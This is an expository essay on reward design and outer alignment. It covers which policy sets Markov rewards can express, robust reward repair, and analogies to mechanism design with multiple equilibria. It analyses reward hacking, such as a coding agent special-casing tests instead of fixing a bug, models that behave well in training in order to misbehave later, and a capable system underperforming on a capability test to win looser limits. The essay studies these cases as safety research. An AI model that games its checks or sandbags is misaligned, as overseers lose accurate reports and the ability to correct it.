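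The example is a version of one by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They describe a task by a *set of acceptable policies*, which can be any non-empty set of deterministic policies, and ask whether some Markov reward expresses it under each of two criteria. Under the *equal* criterion, all the acceptable policies must have the same value and every other policy a lower one, which is the equality demand. Under the *range* criterion, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

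The report task fails both criteria. If each acceptable policy beat each unacceptable one, the two pairs couldn't have the same total.

Suppose the user objects only to two long reports in a day. The equal criterion still fails, because giving three of the four policies the value V forces the fourth to have it as well. A reward of 1 for each short report and 0 for each long one satisfies the range criterion, since the three acceptable policies get 2, 1 and 1 per day and the unacceptable one gets 0. But under this reward a perfect optimiser always writes two short reports, although the user would be just as happy if one of them were long.

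Abel and colleagues also describe a simpler failure. If the agent never reaches a certain state, two policies that differ only in that state earn the same return under every reward, so no reward can separate them when one is acceptable and the other is not.

### A fixed list of best actions in each state

The report example is an instance of a general result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). A set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some Markov reward exactly when each state can be given a non-empty list of actions such that the set consists of all policies that always pick from these lists, including policies that pick at random.

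To see why optimal policies have this form, take any reward and let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. All optimal policies have the same values, so there is only one such Q. A policy is optimal if and only if, in every state, it uses only actions with the highest Q, so these actions form the list for that state. Conversely, given any lists, let the reward be 0 for actions on the list and −1 for all others. A policy that keeps to the lists gets a total of 0, and any other policy gets less.

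(Here "optimal" has to mean optimal from every state. If only the value from the starting state counts, a policy can also do anything it likes in states it never reaches.)

This pattern excludes many sets of policies. With two states and two actions, there are three possible lists of actions for each state, so rewards can single out 3 × 3 = 9 of the 15 non-empty sets of deterministic policies. The other six are the four sets with three policies, "one short and one long", and "both the same". With four states and three actions, rewards can single out 7⁴ = 2,401 of roughly 2.4 × 10²⁴ sets.

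If two acceptable policies differ in k states, then making both optimal makes at least 2ᵏ deterministic policies optimal, because the agent can follow either one in each of those states. Abel and colleagues give the example of the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies satisfy it, and any reward that makes all four optimal also makes every other policy on the grid optimal.

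Rewards also cannot make a randomized policy the only optimal one. Skalse and Abate point out that no Markov reward has "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" as its only optimal policy. For that policy to be optimal, all three moves must be optimal, so always playing rock is optimal too.

Changing the discount rate doesn't help. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the sets of deterministic policies that can be optimal for some reward are the same at every discount rate. Abel and colleagues also report that no reward can express the "one of each" task, even if the designer chooses the transitions between states.

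### Testing a given set

For a particular environment and set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For each policy π, let ρ_π(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. The value of π is then the sum of R(s, a) · ρ_π(s, a) over all states and actions. The ρ's are known numbers, so the value is linear in the unknown rewards R. This makes the search a *linear program*, a type of problem that computers solve quickly:

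- maximise ε, subject to
- all acceptable policies having equal value, and
- every *neighbour* having a value at least ε lower.

A neighbour is an unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state. If the best ε is positive, the rewards that achieve it express the task. If it is zero, no reward does. (The rewards have to stay within some fixed bounds, or doubling them would always double ε.)

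Looking only at neighbours greatly reduces the number of policies to check. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, but only eight differ from any given policy in one state. Checking neighbours is also sufficient, because any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time without ever lowering its value. If such a path started at an acceptable policy and left the acceptable set, its first step outside would be to a neighbour, which the constraints make strictly worse. So the path stays inside, and an optimal policy is acceptable. A path that starts at an unacceptable policy has to enter the set through a neighbour. The starting policy is no better than that neighbour, so it is worse than every acceptable policy.

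The speed depends on letting rewards take any numerical value. If they can only be 0 or 1, the related problem of matching a list of comparisons between policies is *NP-hard*, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were impossible to express. More sets passed the range criterion than the equal one. Fewer passed as the policies in a set became more different from one another, as expected from the 2ᵏ rule. Abel and colleagues caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

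Another experiment used the algorithm to design a reward for a small grid with a goal, a fire and slippery floors. The two acceptable policies never risk slipping into the fire. A standard learning algorithm quickly found one of them under the designed reward, but it settled on slightly different behaviour under the usual reward (+1 for the goal and −1 for the fire).

The designer must also know the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that, for some tasks, each of several environments has a reward that expresses the task, but no single reward expresses it in all of them.

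When a single reward isn't enough, a designer can use several. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) sets a minimum for the discounted total of each reward, and a policy is acceptable if it reaches all of them. For a task like the two reports, he uses one reward that gives 1 for every long report, with a minimum of 2, and another that gives −1, with a minimum of −8. The discounted number of long reports must therefore be between 2 and 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is 0 if no reports are long, about 4.7 if only the evening ones are, about 5.3 if only the morning ones are, and 10 if all are. Only the two acceptable policies meet both minimums.

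Miura proves that this works for every set of deterministic policies, apart from those that differ only in states the agent never reaches, and never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies. The result doesn't extend to agents that randomise. An assistant that tosses a coin before each report has a discounted count of 5 and meets both minimums, although its two reports are the same length on half of the days. No other choice of rewards and minimums would exclude it, because its expected counts are the average of those of the two acceptable policies.

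Another remedy is to let the reward depend on more than the current report, because the impossibility comes from a reward that depends on that report alone. If the evening state recorded the length of the morning report, the evening reward could be higher for a report of the other length.

### Making one acceptable policy the only optimum

The subset demand is much easier to meet. The designer can pick one acceptable deterministic policy and give a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes the action that policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. The chosen policy then has a return of 0, and any policy that ever departs from it in a state the agent reaches has a negative return. Any other optimal policy differs from the chosen one only in states it never reaches, so it behaves identically. In the reports example, the designer could require a short report in the morning and a long one in the evening,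 and the user would be satisfied every day.

The construction needs at least one acceptable policy to be deterministic. Any construction would need this, because a finite Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. So some reward makes every optimal policy acceptable except in tasks like the rock-paper-scissors one, where every deterministic policy is unacceptable. Skalse and Abate call the problem "rather trivial" if a task is just a desired policy.

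In practice, reward designers find the subset demand hard to meet because they can't make the reward depend on every state and every action. In the leap-year task, for example, the reward depends only on which tests pass, and no reward calculated from those results can distinguish F from S.

The construction also assumes that the designer can specify the right action in each state. If she could do that for a programming task, she would already have the program and would have no reason to train an agent to write it.

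Even when the designer can distinguish good actions from bad ones, she may want to change the reward as little as possible, either because she pays it in money or because it already encodes a goal she doesn't want to distort.

### Leaving a margin

A reward with a unique, acceptable optimum gives little assurance if training never reaches that optimum. In the cleaning example of Skalse and colleagues, a robot earns 1 for each of three rooms it cleans, but the rooms' true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. The only optimum is to clean all three, as intended. But a robot that does not clean all three earns more for cleaning the attic and the bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth more than the other two together.

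Skalse and Abate set a stricter requirement, that the reward rank all policies correctly, including the poor ones, because it is often impossible to find the best policy in complex environments. They find that a reward can do this for almost none of the tasks that involve a non-linear trade-off between several goals, an aversion to risk, or a requirement about what the agent could have done, such as always being able to return to the start.

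A less severe demand is that every policy within some distance ε of the optimum be acceptable. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, study this version. The environment comes with an original reward R̄, and the designer replaces it with R. In certain states some actions are *inadmissible*, and a policy is admissible if it takes none of them in the states it reaches. The agent adopts some deterministic policy whose average discounted reward under R is within ε of the best. The designer doesn't know which, so she plans for the worst case:

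minimise over R the largest value of ‖R̄ − R‖ − λ · (the average reward of π under R̄),

where π ranges over the policies the agent might adopt, and all of these have to be admissible. ‖R̄ − R‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the entries of the reward. The number λ says how much she cares about performance on the original reward relative to the cost of changing it.

Suppose there is one state and three actions. Gaming the check earns 10, the intended solution earns 9, and doing nothing earns 0. Only gaming is inadmissible, and ε is 0.5, so the intended solution has to beat gaming by 0.5. The solution of Banihashem and colleagues sets a threshold x, raises the intended action to x + 0.5, and cuts every other action that earns more than x down to x, whether or not that action is admissible. The threshold is the point at which the total of the cuts equals the rise:

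10 − x = (x + 0.5) − 9, so x = 9.25.

| Action | Original reward | New reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 10 | 9.25 | −0.75 |
| Intended solution | 9 | 9.75 | +0.75 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The size of the change is the square root of 0.75² + 0.75², about 1.06. Changing only one of the two entries would make it 1.5, because squaring weights one large change more heavily than two small ones.

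If three separate exploits each earn 10, the threshold rises to 9.625, so each exploit loses 0.375 and the intended solution gains 1.125. The more exploits there are, the more the smallest repair relies on raising the reward for the intended solution rather than on penalising the exploits. That requires a way to recognise the intended solution, which is usually the difficult part.

The gap must be larger in states where the agent spends less time. If the agent spends a tenth of its discounted time in a state, a mistake there lowers the average reward by a tenth of the gap, so the gap has to be 5 instead of 0.5. In the example, the new rewards would be 7 for gaming and 12 for the intended solution. A designer who worries about a rare but serious form of gaming therefore has to change the reward most in the states where the agent spends the least time.

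The formula applies when the agent's actions don't affect the next state, so each state can be treated separately. When actions do affect the next state, finding the change with the lowest cost is NP-hard, even if λ is 0. It is even NP-hard to approximate the lowest cost within a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of state-action pairs. The problem is hard because there can be exponentially many admissible policies, and the designer has to find which one the agent can be steered towards at the lowest cost. A solution always exists if at least one policy is admissible, so the difficulty is only in minimizing the cost.

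Banihashem and colleagues therefore prove bounds instead. Let Δ be how much average reward the best admissible policy gives up compared with the best policy overall, both measured on the original reward. The cost of the change plus λ times the loss in performance is at least

(λ + (1 − γ)/2) · Δ

and at most

(λ + 1/μ) · Δ + (ε/μ) · √(number of state-action pairs),

where γ is the discount factor and μ is the smallest share of discounted time that any deterministic policy spends in a state it reaches. (Strictly, the bounds are for a closely related problem in which the designer steers the agent to a single admissible policy.) In the worked example, Δ is 1 and μ is 1. With λ = 0 and γ = 0.9, the bounds put the cost between 0.05 and 1.87, and the true figure is 1.06. A second pair of bounds uses the loss from single actions instead of whole policies.

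They also wrote a search algorithm and tried it on three small grids. In one of them, the goals are worth 50, 10 and 5, and the action leading to the first is inadmissible. With the weights they used, the algorithm made all near-optimal policies admissible by steering the agent to the goal worth 5, because steering it to the one worth 10 would have required a larger change.

The guarantee covers only deterministic policies, which leaves a serious gap. In the worked example, an agent that games the check 90% of the time and otherwise does the intended thing earns 0.9 · 9.25 + 0.1 · 9.75 = 9.3, which is within 0.5 of the optimum, 9.75. Language models sample their outputs, so their policies are normally stochastic.

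In general, if the gap between the rewards for the intended solution and gaming is g, a policy within ε of the optimum can game with probability up to ε/g. To keep gaming below 5% with ε = 0.5, the gap has to be 10, and the new rewards would be 4.5 and 14.5. No finite gap reduces this limit to zero. If the designer finds any chance of gaming unacceptable, however small, there is no margin, because some unacceptable policies will always be arbitrarily close to the optimum.

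### Two definitions of outer alignment

AI alignment researchers discuss the same demands under the name *outer alignment*, which concerns whether a training objective is good, leaving aside whether training succeeds in optimising it. They define the term in more than one way.

- **All optima:** an objective is outer aligned if every model that is optimal on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, is aligned. "Aligned" means roughly that the goal the model's behaviour serves wouldn't lead it to do things people consider harmful.
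- **One winner:** an objective is outer aligned if some aligned policy earns a higher average reward on the training data than every unaligned policy.

The two definitions are logically equivalent if they refer to the same data and an optimum exists, even though one sounds like a claim about "every" and the other like a claim about "some". If an aligned policy g earns more than every unaligned policy, then no unaligned policy can be optimal, so all the optima are aligned. Conversely, suppose all the optima are aligned, and let g be one of them. An unaligned policy isn't optimal, so it earns less than g. Both definitions therefore make the subset demand that every optimal policy be in G, where G is the set of aligned policies.

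If no optimal policy exists, requiring every optimal policy to be aligned is weaker than requiring some aligned policy to earn more than every unaligned one. Suppose aligned and unaligned policies can both earn rewards arbitrarily close to 1, but every policy earns less than 1. The first requirement holds trivially because there are no optimal policies, but the second fails because no aligned policy earns more than all the unaligned ones. This can't happen in a finite Markov decision process, where an optimal policy always exists.

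The practical difference between the definitions is that the one-winner definition uses only the training data, while the all-optima definition uses every input the model ever receives, including after deployment. In the leap-year task, policies tie on the training questions and no aligned policy wins, so the objective isn't outer aligned by the one-winner definition. The all-optima definition also counts the later question about 2100, which leaves the true rule as the only optimal policy, so the objective is outer aligned by that definition. When the reward comes from three fixed tests of a program, the result is the same under both definitions because no amount of further data breaks the tie.

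One objection to the all-optima definition is that a model will only ever see a finite number of inputs, so it could memorise the right answer to each and score perfectly. If such a model doesn't count as aligned, then no objective is outer aligned and the definition is useless.

The definition requires a model to give the best answer to every input it actually receives, in training and afterwards. A lookup table that met this requirement would never do anything wrong. The definition doesn't cover inputs the model could have received but didn't. Covering them would make the condition stronger and harder to state.

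The reply preserves the definition, but a designer can't check the condition before deployment, because training on past inputs can't be expected to produce a table that is right about every input it will ever receive. The reply also assumes that the reward makes sense for every input the model receives after deployment. The defender of the definition concedes that the original reward might not be well defined over the whole world, and that the concept starts to break down where it isn't.

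The same reasoning explains why this definition never counts deception as a failure of the objective. A model that behaves well in training in order to misbehave later has to misbehave on some input. If that input is part of the data and the reward scores it correctly, the model wasn't optimal. Critics reply that such an input may be rare in training and common in deployment, so the model could lose almost no reward in training and still do great harm. This is the same problem that rare states, discussed above, pose for a designer who can only get near the optimum.

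### An optimum no worse than a reference

A designer who can't make every optimum acceptable might settle for an optimum that is no worse than something she already has. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, offer a guarantee of this kind. They start with a flawed reward written by a person and a *reference policy*, such as one copied from human drivers. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

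1. Find a policy that is optimal under the current reward.
2. Ask people to compare its behaviour with that of the reference policy.
3. Learn a correction to the reward that fits all the comparisons so far.

They prove that if step 1 finds the same policy twice in a row, that policy does at least as well as the reference policy on the true reward. The proof assumes that people compare every trajectory the policy can produce with every trajectory the reference can produce, that they never make a mistake, and that the corrected reward fits all their answers. It also assumes that people judge each trajectory by how much it loses compared with optimal play. The policy is optimal under the corrected reward, so it loses nothing by that measure and does no worse than the reference. Because the corrected reward agrees with people's answers, the same holds on the true reward.

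The argument covers only the policy that was compared. Suppose a real fix has a true value of 1, doing nothing has 0, and a special-cased program has −1 because it hides the bug. The flawed reward assigns them 1, 0 and 1, and the reference policy does nothing.

| Policy | True reward | Flawed reward | Compared with the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine fix | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Special case | −1 | 1 | No |
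| Nothing (reference) | 0 | 0 | — |

If step 1 happens to return the genuine fix, people prefer it to doing nothing. The flawed reward also ranks it higher, so no correction is needed. The next round returns the genuine fix again, which is no worse than the reference, as the theorem guarantees. But the special case is still optimal under the final reward, and it is worse than the reference. Someone who trained a new agent on that reward could get either the genuine fix or the special case.

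So the guarantee covers only one optimal policy and doesn't ensure that every optimal policy is acceptable, even if "acceptable" means "no worse than the reference". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also conclude that the repaired reward is unhackable under two definitions. They apply the definition of Skalse and colleagues only to the two policies that people compared, so that conclusion is sound. Under the definition from *Correlated Proxies*, with the reference policy as the base policy, the conclusion holds only if every policy that is optimal under the repaired reward does at least as well as the reference.

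Their experiments give some evidence about other policies. They tested their method on four simulated tasks (managing a pandemic, dosing insulin, controlling traffic and watering tomatoes), using the true reward to simulate the human answers, and it matched or beat the alternatives on all four. New agents trained from scratch on the repaired rewards for three of the tasks did nearly as well as possible. With much longer training on the insulin task, however, true performance eventually deteriorated, so a higher score on the repaired reward then meant worse treatment for the simulated patient.

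The strength of the guarantee also depends on the reference policy. The method did about as well with a randomly initialised reference, but a guarantee of being no worse than a random policy is very weak. In that case the theorem explains little of the good results, which come from the comparisons and the information in the original reward.

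## Whether multiple optima and multiple equilibria are the same problem

Requiring every optimum to be acceptable has the same logical form as requiring every equilibrium to be acceptable. This suggests that economists may already have solved the reward designer's problem.

1. A reward function is a mechanism with one participant.
2. The equilibria of a mechanism with one participant are its optima.
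3. The designer wants all of them to be acceptable.
4. So what economists know about full implementation applies to reward functions.

Garrido-Merchán (2026) states the first premise in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a reference work that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning. The designer commits to a reward function, and the agent responds with an optimal policy. Choosing the reward so that this policy is the desired one is mechanism design with a single agent.

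The second premise holds by definition, since a lone participant can only deviate alone. The third premise is reasonable if the designer can't predict which optimum training will reach.

The step to the conclusion is weak because much of implementation theory relies on having several participants. A mechanism with one participant is just a menu from which she picks her favorite option. In the energy problem, Alice always prefers gas to oil and Bob always prefers oil to gas, so no menu offered to only one of them gets the authority oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Maskin's two-by-two table gets both results by making the outcome depend on both of their choices. A reward function for one agent involves no second informed party with different interests.

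A single agent also makes one thing easier, because its behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects others to do.

### A small bonus settles a tie

All the optimal policies of a reward function earn the same expected reward, so a small change to the reward can break the tie between them. If the leap-year reward were 1.01 for the genuine fix F and 1 for the special case S, "always F" would be the only optimum.

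In general, the designer could break ties by adding a small multiple ε of the true reward to the reward she uses. A finite task has finitely many deterministic policies, so every suboptimal one falls short of the optimum by at least some fixed gap, which a small enough ε can't close. The new optima are therefore the old optima with the highest true reward. This works only if the reward can depend on something that differs between the tied policies.

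Bad equilibria among several participants need not be ties. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter 2003, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2004) studies the cost of ruling them out in a team contract. In a version with two workers, each decides privately whether to work on a joint project, at a cost of 1. The project succeeds with probability 0.2 if neither works, 0.4 if one does and 0.9 if both do. The employer sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays each worker a bonus of 2 if it does.

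| A worker's expected payoff | Colleague works | Colleague shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 0.9 · 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.4 · 2 − 1 = −0.2 |
| Shirks | 0.4 · 2 = 0.8 | 0.2 · 2 = 0.4 |

Joint effort is an equilibrium, and any bonus above 2 makes it strict. Joint shirking is also a strict equilibrium, because working alone would lower a worker's payoff from 0.4 to −0.2. Both workers prefer joint effort, so they have no motive to collude as the sales managers did. They can still get stuck in joint shirking, because at a bonus of 2.1, a worker does better by working only if the colleague is more than 92% likely to work too.

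To exclude joint shirking, the employer must make one worker willing to work even if the other shirks. That requires 0.4b − 1 > 0.2b, or a bonus b above 5. Once that worker is certain to work, a bonus just above 2 is enough for the other. Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, gives the general formula for workers whose efforts reinforce one another. The employer ranks the workers and pays each a bonus equal to his cost of effort divided by the amount his effort adds to the probability of success when only those ranked above him work. Here the bonuses are 1/0.2 = 5 and 1/0.5 = 2. The expected total payment rises from 0.9 · 4 = 3.6 to 0.9 · 7 = 6.3, and two identical workers receive very different bonuses.

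In lecture slides with the same title, Winter (2024) compares the team with a single agent who can do all the tasks. With the numbers above, a lone worker who does both jobs at a cost of 1 each gets the following from a bonus of b.

| What the lone worker does | Expected payoff | At b = 20/7 ≈ 2.86 |
|---|---|---|
| Both jobs | 0.9b − 2 | 0.57 |
| One job | 0.4b − 1 | 0.14 |
| Neither | 0.2b | 0.57 |

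With a bonus of 20/7, doing both jobs ties with doing nothing, and with any higher bonus, doing both jobs is the only optimum. The employer can therefore move from "some optimum is good" to "every optimum is good" at an arbitrarily small extra cost. For the two workers, the corresponding cost is 2.7 per project.

The extra cost arises because one worker's effort is worth more when the other also works. If each added 0.35 to the probability of success regardless of the other, a bonus just above 2.86 would make both work, whatever each expected the other to do. Hatakeyama describes two consultants preparing an analysis and a report. If each does one task, the project can succeed only if both work, so no bonus makes working alone worthwhile and joint shirking is always an equilibrium. If each does half of both tasks, one consultant working alone gives a 50% chance of success, so any bonus above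 twice the cost of effort rules out joint shirking.

### Cheaper ways to exclude the bad equilibrium

Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, lower the cost by making the offers private. In the first step of their method, applied to Winter's contract, the first worker is offered slightly more than 5 or slightly more than 2, with equal probability, and only he is told which. He will certainly work if he gets the high offer. The second worker therefore knows that he works at least half the time, so her effort adds at least ½ · 0.5 + ½ · 0.2 = 0.35 to the probability of success, and an offer just above 2.86 is enough for her. Because the first worker can then rely on her to work, he works even when his own offer is low. The expected bill is about 5.7. If both workers are unsure of their rank, it can fall to about 5.1, and identical workers get nearly identical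 pay.

In *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, Yuan (2026) uses a public message to remove the rest of the extra cost. Suppose both workers are due a bonus of 2.1. Before work starts, the first may publicly claim a single bonus of 4.3 instead, which leaves the second with nothing.

| What the first worker does | His expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Claims the large bonus, then shirks | 0.2 · 4.3 = 0.86, since the colleague shirks too |
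| Declines it, then shirks | at most 0.4 · 2.1 = 0.84 |
| Declines it, then works alongside the colleague | 0.9 · 2.1 − 1 = 0.89 |

A first worker who planned to shirk would do better to claim the bonus. If he declines it, his colleague can therefore conclude that he will work, and so she works too. His best choice is then to decline the bonus and work. The employer pays 3.78 in total, and she can bring this as close to 3.6 as she likes by reducing the bonuses.

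The argument requires the colleague to reason from what the first worker gave up. Yuan notes that the game also has a bad subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the first worker claims the bonus because both would shirk if he declined it. Ruling it out requires assuming that people avoid weakly dominated strategies. So a designer facing several participants has to pay more, keep secrets, or assume more about how people reason, while a designer facing one agent has to do none of these if her reward can depend on what distinguishes the optima.

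### Who breaks the ties

This difference explains why contract theorists assume that when an employer (the *principal*) deals with one agent, an indifferent agent does whatever suits the principal best. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) calls this the canonical tie-breaking rule.

The rule matters a great deal because the principal lowers the payments until the agent is just willing to take the action she wants, which leaves him indifferent. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) gives an example where the optimal contract leaves the agent indifferent between all his actions. The principal expects a profit of 2.95 if he picks the right one and less if he picks any other. In such cases the rule replaces a tiny extra payment. For example, raising the lone worker's bonus slightly above 20/7 would make the rule unnecessary.

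Game theorists make the choice explicit in *Stackelberg games*, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. The follower breaks ties in the leader's favour in the strong, or optimistic, solution and against her in the weak, or pessimistic, one. In an example by Garrido-Merchán, the leader commits to playing her first action with probability p. The follower's choice gives her 3 + p if p is below ½ and 1 + p if it is above. At exactly ½ he is indifferent, and she gets 3.5 or 1.5 depending on how he breaks the tie. A pessimistic leader could choose p = 0.499 and get 3.499. She has no best choice, because she could always move a little closer to ½, but she can get almost as much as an optimistic leader.

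Optimism therefore corresponds to partial implementation, and pessimism to requiring that every optimum or equilibrium be good. With one follower the two usually differ only slightly, whereas in Winter's contract the figures are 3.6 and 6.3. Halac and colleagues note that in their team setting, making joint effort the only equilibrium is equivalent to ensuring it happens when the worst equilibrium always arises. In a later survey, *Contracting for Coordination*, Halac (2025) accordingly has the principal maximise what she is guaranteed across all equilibria.

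The gap can be large even with one follower if the leader can't make the small change. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example on a small grid, motivated by network security. An attacker can take a path to a target worth 3 to him or a path to one worth 2. A defender with a budget of 1 can place a decoy on the second path that is worth up to 1 to the attacker, and she gains 1 if he visits it. If she spends the whole budget, the two paths tie at 3, and she gets 1 or 0 depending on how he breaks the tie. A smaller decoy never attracts him, but a budget slightly above 1 would let her make him strictly prefer the second path.

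Wu and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the defender can reach the best optimistic payoff with budget left over. Some allocation of decoys then gives her that payoff however the attacker breaks ties. Raising every decoy slightly adds more to the value of the paths she prefers, which is the same trick as adding a small multiple of the true reward.

In a variation of their example, two paths lead past the decoy to the same target. These are always worth the same to the attacker, so no decoy can make his choice unique. They are also equally good for the defender, so she has no reason to mind. A designer needs every optimum to be acceptable, which is possible even when a unique optimum isn't.

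A verifier that can return only 0 or 1 creates a difficulty like the defender's budget. It can't score F slightly higher than S when both pass, so the reward designer has to make S fail at least some of the time. *The Game Changer Problem* (2026) studies a similarly restricted designer, who rewrites a game's payoffs using only values from a fixed set so that a chosen outcome becomes the only equilibrium.

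The canonical rule is also harder to defend for a trained model than for an employee. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (2025) includes the rule as a recommended action in the contract, which an indifferent agent may as well follow. The coding agent's instruction to fix the bug resembles such a recommendation. But training strengthens whatever earned the reward, so when both S and F pass, it strengthens them equally.

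### Preferences the designer writes herself

Monotonicity limits Maskin's designer because she doesn't know the participants' preferences. A reward designer seems much better placed, because she writes the reward herself. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) confirm this for an agent whose preferences and abilities are known and who gets no private information before acting. Rewards can then support any policy the agent can carry out.

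A reward designer is limited because a reward can respond only to what an evaluator can measure about the agent's action and the situation. Bergemann and colleagues describe a range of cases, from no measurement, where rewards are futile, to exact measurement of both the action and the situation, where the designer can get exactly what she wants. Most training lies somewhere in between.

Maskin's designer can use a preference reversal without observing anything herself, because a participant who knows the state raises the objection for her. When there is one agent and the designer writes the reward, the counterpart of a preference reversal is an observable difference between intended and unintended solutions. Such a difference is necessary to rule out the unintended solutions, but not always sufficient.

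### Which measurements are enough

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of measured quantities, such as the number of tests passed or lines added, and the designer chooses the weights. A policy's *measurement* is the list of its expected totals, one for each quantity. The policy's expected reward is the weighted sum of these totals, so two policies with the same measurement earn the same expected reward whatever the weights.

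In a finite Markov decision process, the attainable measurements form a convex shape with finitely many corners. With one quantity it is an interval, and with two it is usually a polygon. The result is:

*The designer can choose weights that make every optimal policy acceptable if and only if some corner of the shape is one that only acceptable policies reach.*

Suppose such a corner exists. Like any corner, it scores higher than every other point of the shape under some choice of weights. With those weights, the optimal policies are exactly those that reach the corner, and they are all acceptable.

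Conversely, suppose some weights make every optimal policy acceptable. The highest-scoring points form a corner, an edge, a larger face or the whole shape, each of which contains at least one corner. Every policy that reaches such a corner is optimal and therefore acceptable.

In the leap-year task, suppose the designer accepts only "always F" and measures only whether the program passes. The probability of passing can be anything from 0 to 1, so the corners are 0 and 1. Only "always N" reaches 0, and F, S and all their mixtures reach 1. Unacceptable policies reach both corners, so no reward based on pass or fail can make "always F" the only optimum.

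Now suppose the designer adds a hidden test, for a year drawn at random, that S fails 30% of the time and F always passes. The program passes only if it gets all the tests right. F now passes with probability 1, S with 0.7 and N with 0. Only "always F" is certain to pass, so any positive reward for passing makes it the only optimum.

The size of the reward begins to matter when S has some other advantage. Suppose F takes effort that lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5, perhaps through a penalty for long answers, and S and N take no effort.

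| Action | Probability of passing | Cost of effort | Payoff if passing earns 1 | Payoff if passing earns 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| S | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

F beats S when r − 0.5 > 0.7r, so the reward r for passing must exceed 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. In general, it must exceed the effort saved divided by the probability that the hidden test catches S. If the test caught S only 3% of the time, the reward would have to exceed 16.7. A reward that large would be expensive for an employer, but Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards for AI agents can be free and unbounded. So a test that seldom catches S can be enough in principle, though no reward is large enough if the test never catches S.

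The designer in this example can't choose the weight on effort. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* states a condition from contract theory that covers this case. A principal can get the agent to take an action, up to tie-breaking, if and only if no mixture of the other actions produces the same distribution of outcomes at a lower cost. This is the condition for the action to be *an* optimum. By the same reasoning, the principal can make it the *only* optimum if and only if no mixture of the others produces the same distribution at the same or a lower cost. The two conditions differ only when such a mixture costs exactly as much as the action, so the gap is again narrow with one agent.

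Which solution is optimal also depends on what the agent can do. Suppose a model's attempts at a genuine fix (F) succeed only 60% of the time, while special-casing (S) still passes 70% of the time. The model then maximizes its probability of passing by always special-casing. S is therefore its only optimum, although F is the only optimum for a perfect programmer under the same reward and hidden test.

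The assistant that should write one short and one long report a day shows why an observable difference between acceptable and unacceptable policies isn't enough. Suppose the designer measures only the discounted number of long reports, the count that Miura's two minimums kept within a range. This count distinguishes the acceptable policies from the other deterministic ones. But its lowest and highest values come from unacceptable policies, writing no long reports and writing only long reports, and no weight on the count can make a value in between the only optimum. If she counts long morning reports and long evening reports separately, the possible pairs of counts form a rectangle. Its corners correspond to the four deterministic policies, two of which are acceptable, and she can make either of those two the only optimum.

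### When the agent has preferences of its own

The comparison so far assumes that the agent cares about the reward as written, but Bergemann and colleagues treat a trained system as having, or at least behaving as if it had, preferences that the designer doesn't know. The reward is only added to these preferences. The designer then knows nearly as little about the agent's preferences as Maskin's designer does.

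In one of their examples, the right action is a number between 0 and 1 that the system observes but the designer doesn't. A system with bias b prefers an action b higher than the right one. Its capability sets the largest action it can take, and the designer can cap the actions she permits. When she knows the bias, the best cap is 1 − b.

Suppose one system has a capability of 0.8 and a bias of 0.1, and another has a capability of 1 and a bias of 0.4. She would like to let the weaker system use its full capability of 0.8 and cap the stronger one at 0.6. But the stronger system can underperform on the capability test, be mistaken for the weaker one and get the looser cap. If the stronger system were the less biased one, she would lose nothing by not knowing which was which, because the weaker one can't fake a higher capability.

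Bergemann and colleagues require the intended behaviour to be an equilibrium, but not the only one. They leave full implementation to future work and suggest that it could help deter collusion between agents. For an agent with unknown preferences, then, the analogy with Maskin's problem is closer, but the question of bad equilibria is still mostly open.

### Gaming as the best choice

On a rival view, the question of multiple optima hardly arises, because gaming earns the highest reward. Garrido-Merchán treats reward hacking as a failure of incentive compatibility. When a model trained on a reward fitted to human judgments exploits that reward's flaws, he describes it as "the follower doing its job on a misspecified commitment", like a contractor who makes the most of a badly written contract.

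If incentive compatibility fails, the intended behaviour isn't optimal, so even partial implementation fails. This happens when the reward misranks behaviours, but not in the leap-year tie. There, F is optimal and the reward is incentive compatible in the economists' sense, although gaming earns just as much reward. Garrido-Merchán also describes incentive compatibility as the condition that reward hacking "does not pay". If that means hacking must earn strictly less than the intended behaviour, the condition is stronger than ordinary incentive compatibility, because it requires every optimum to be good.

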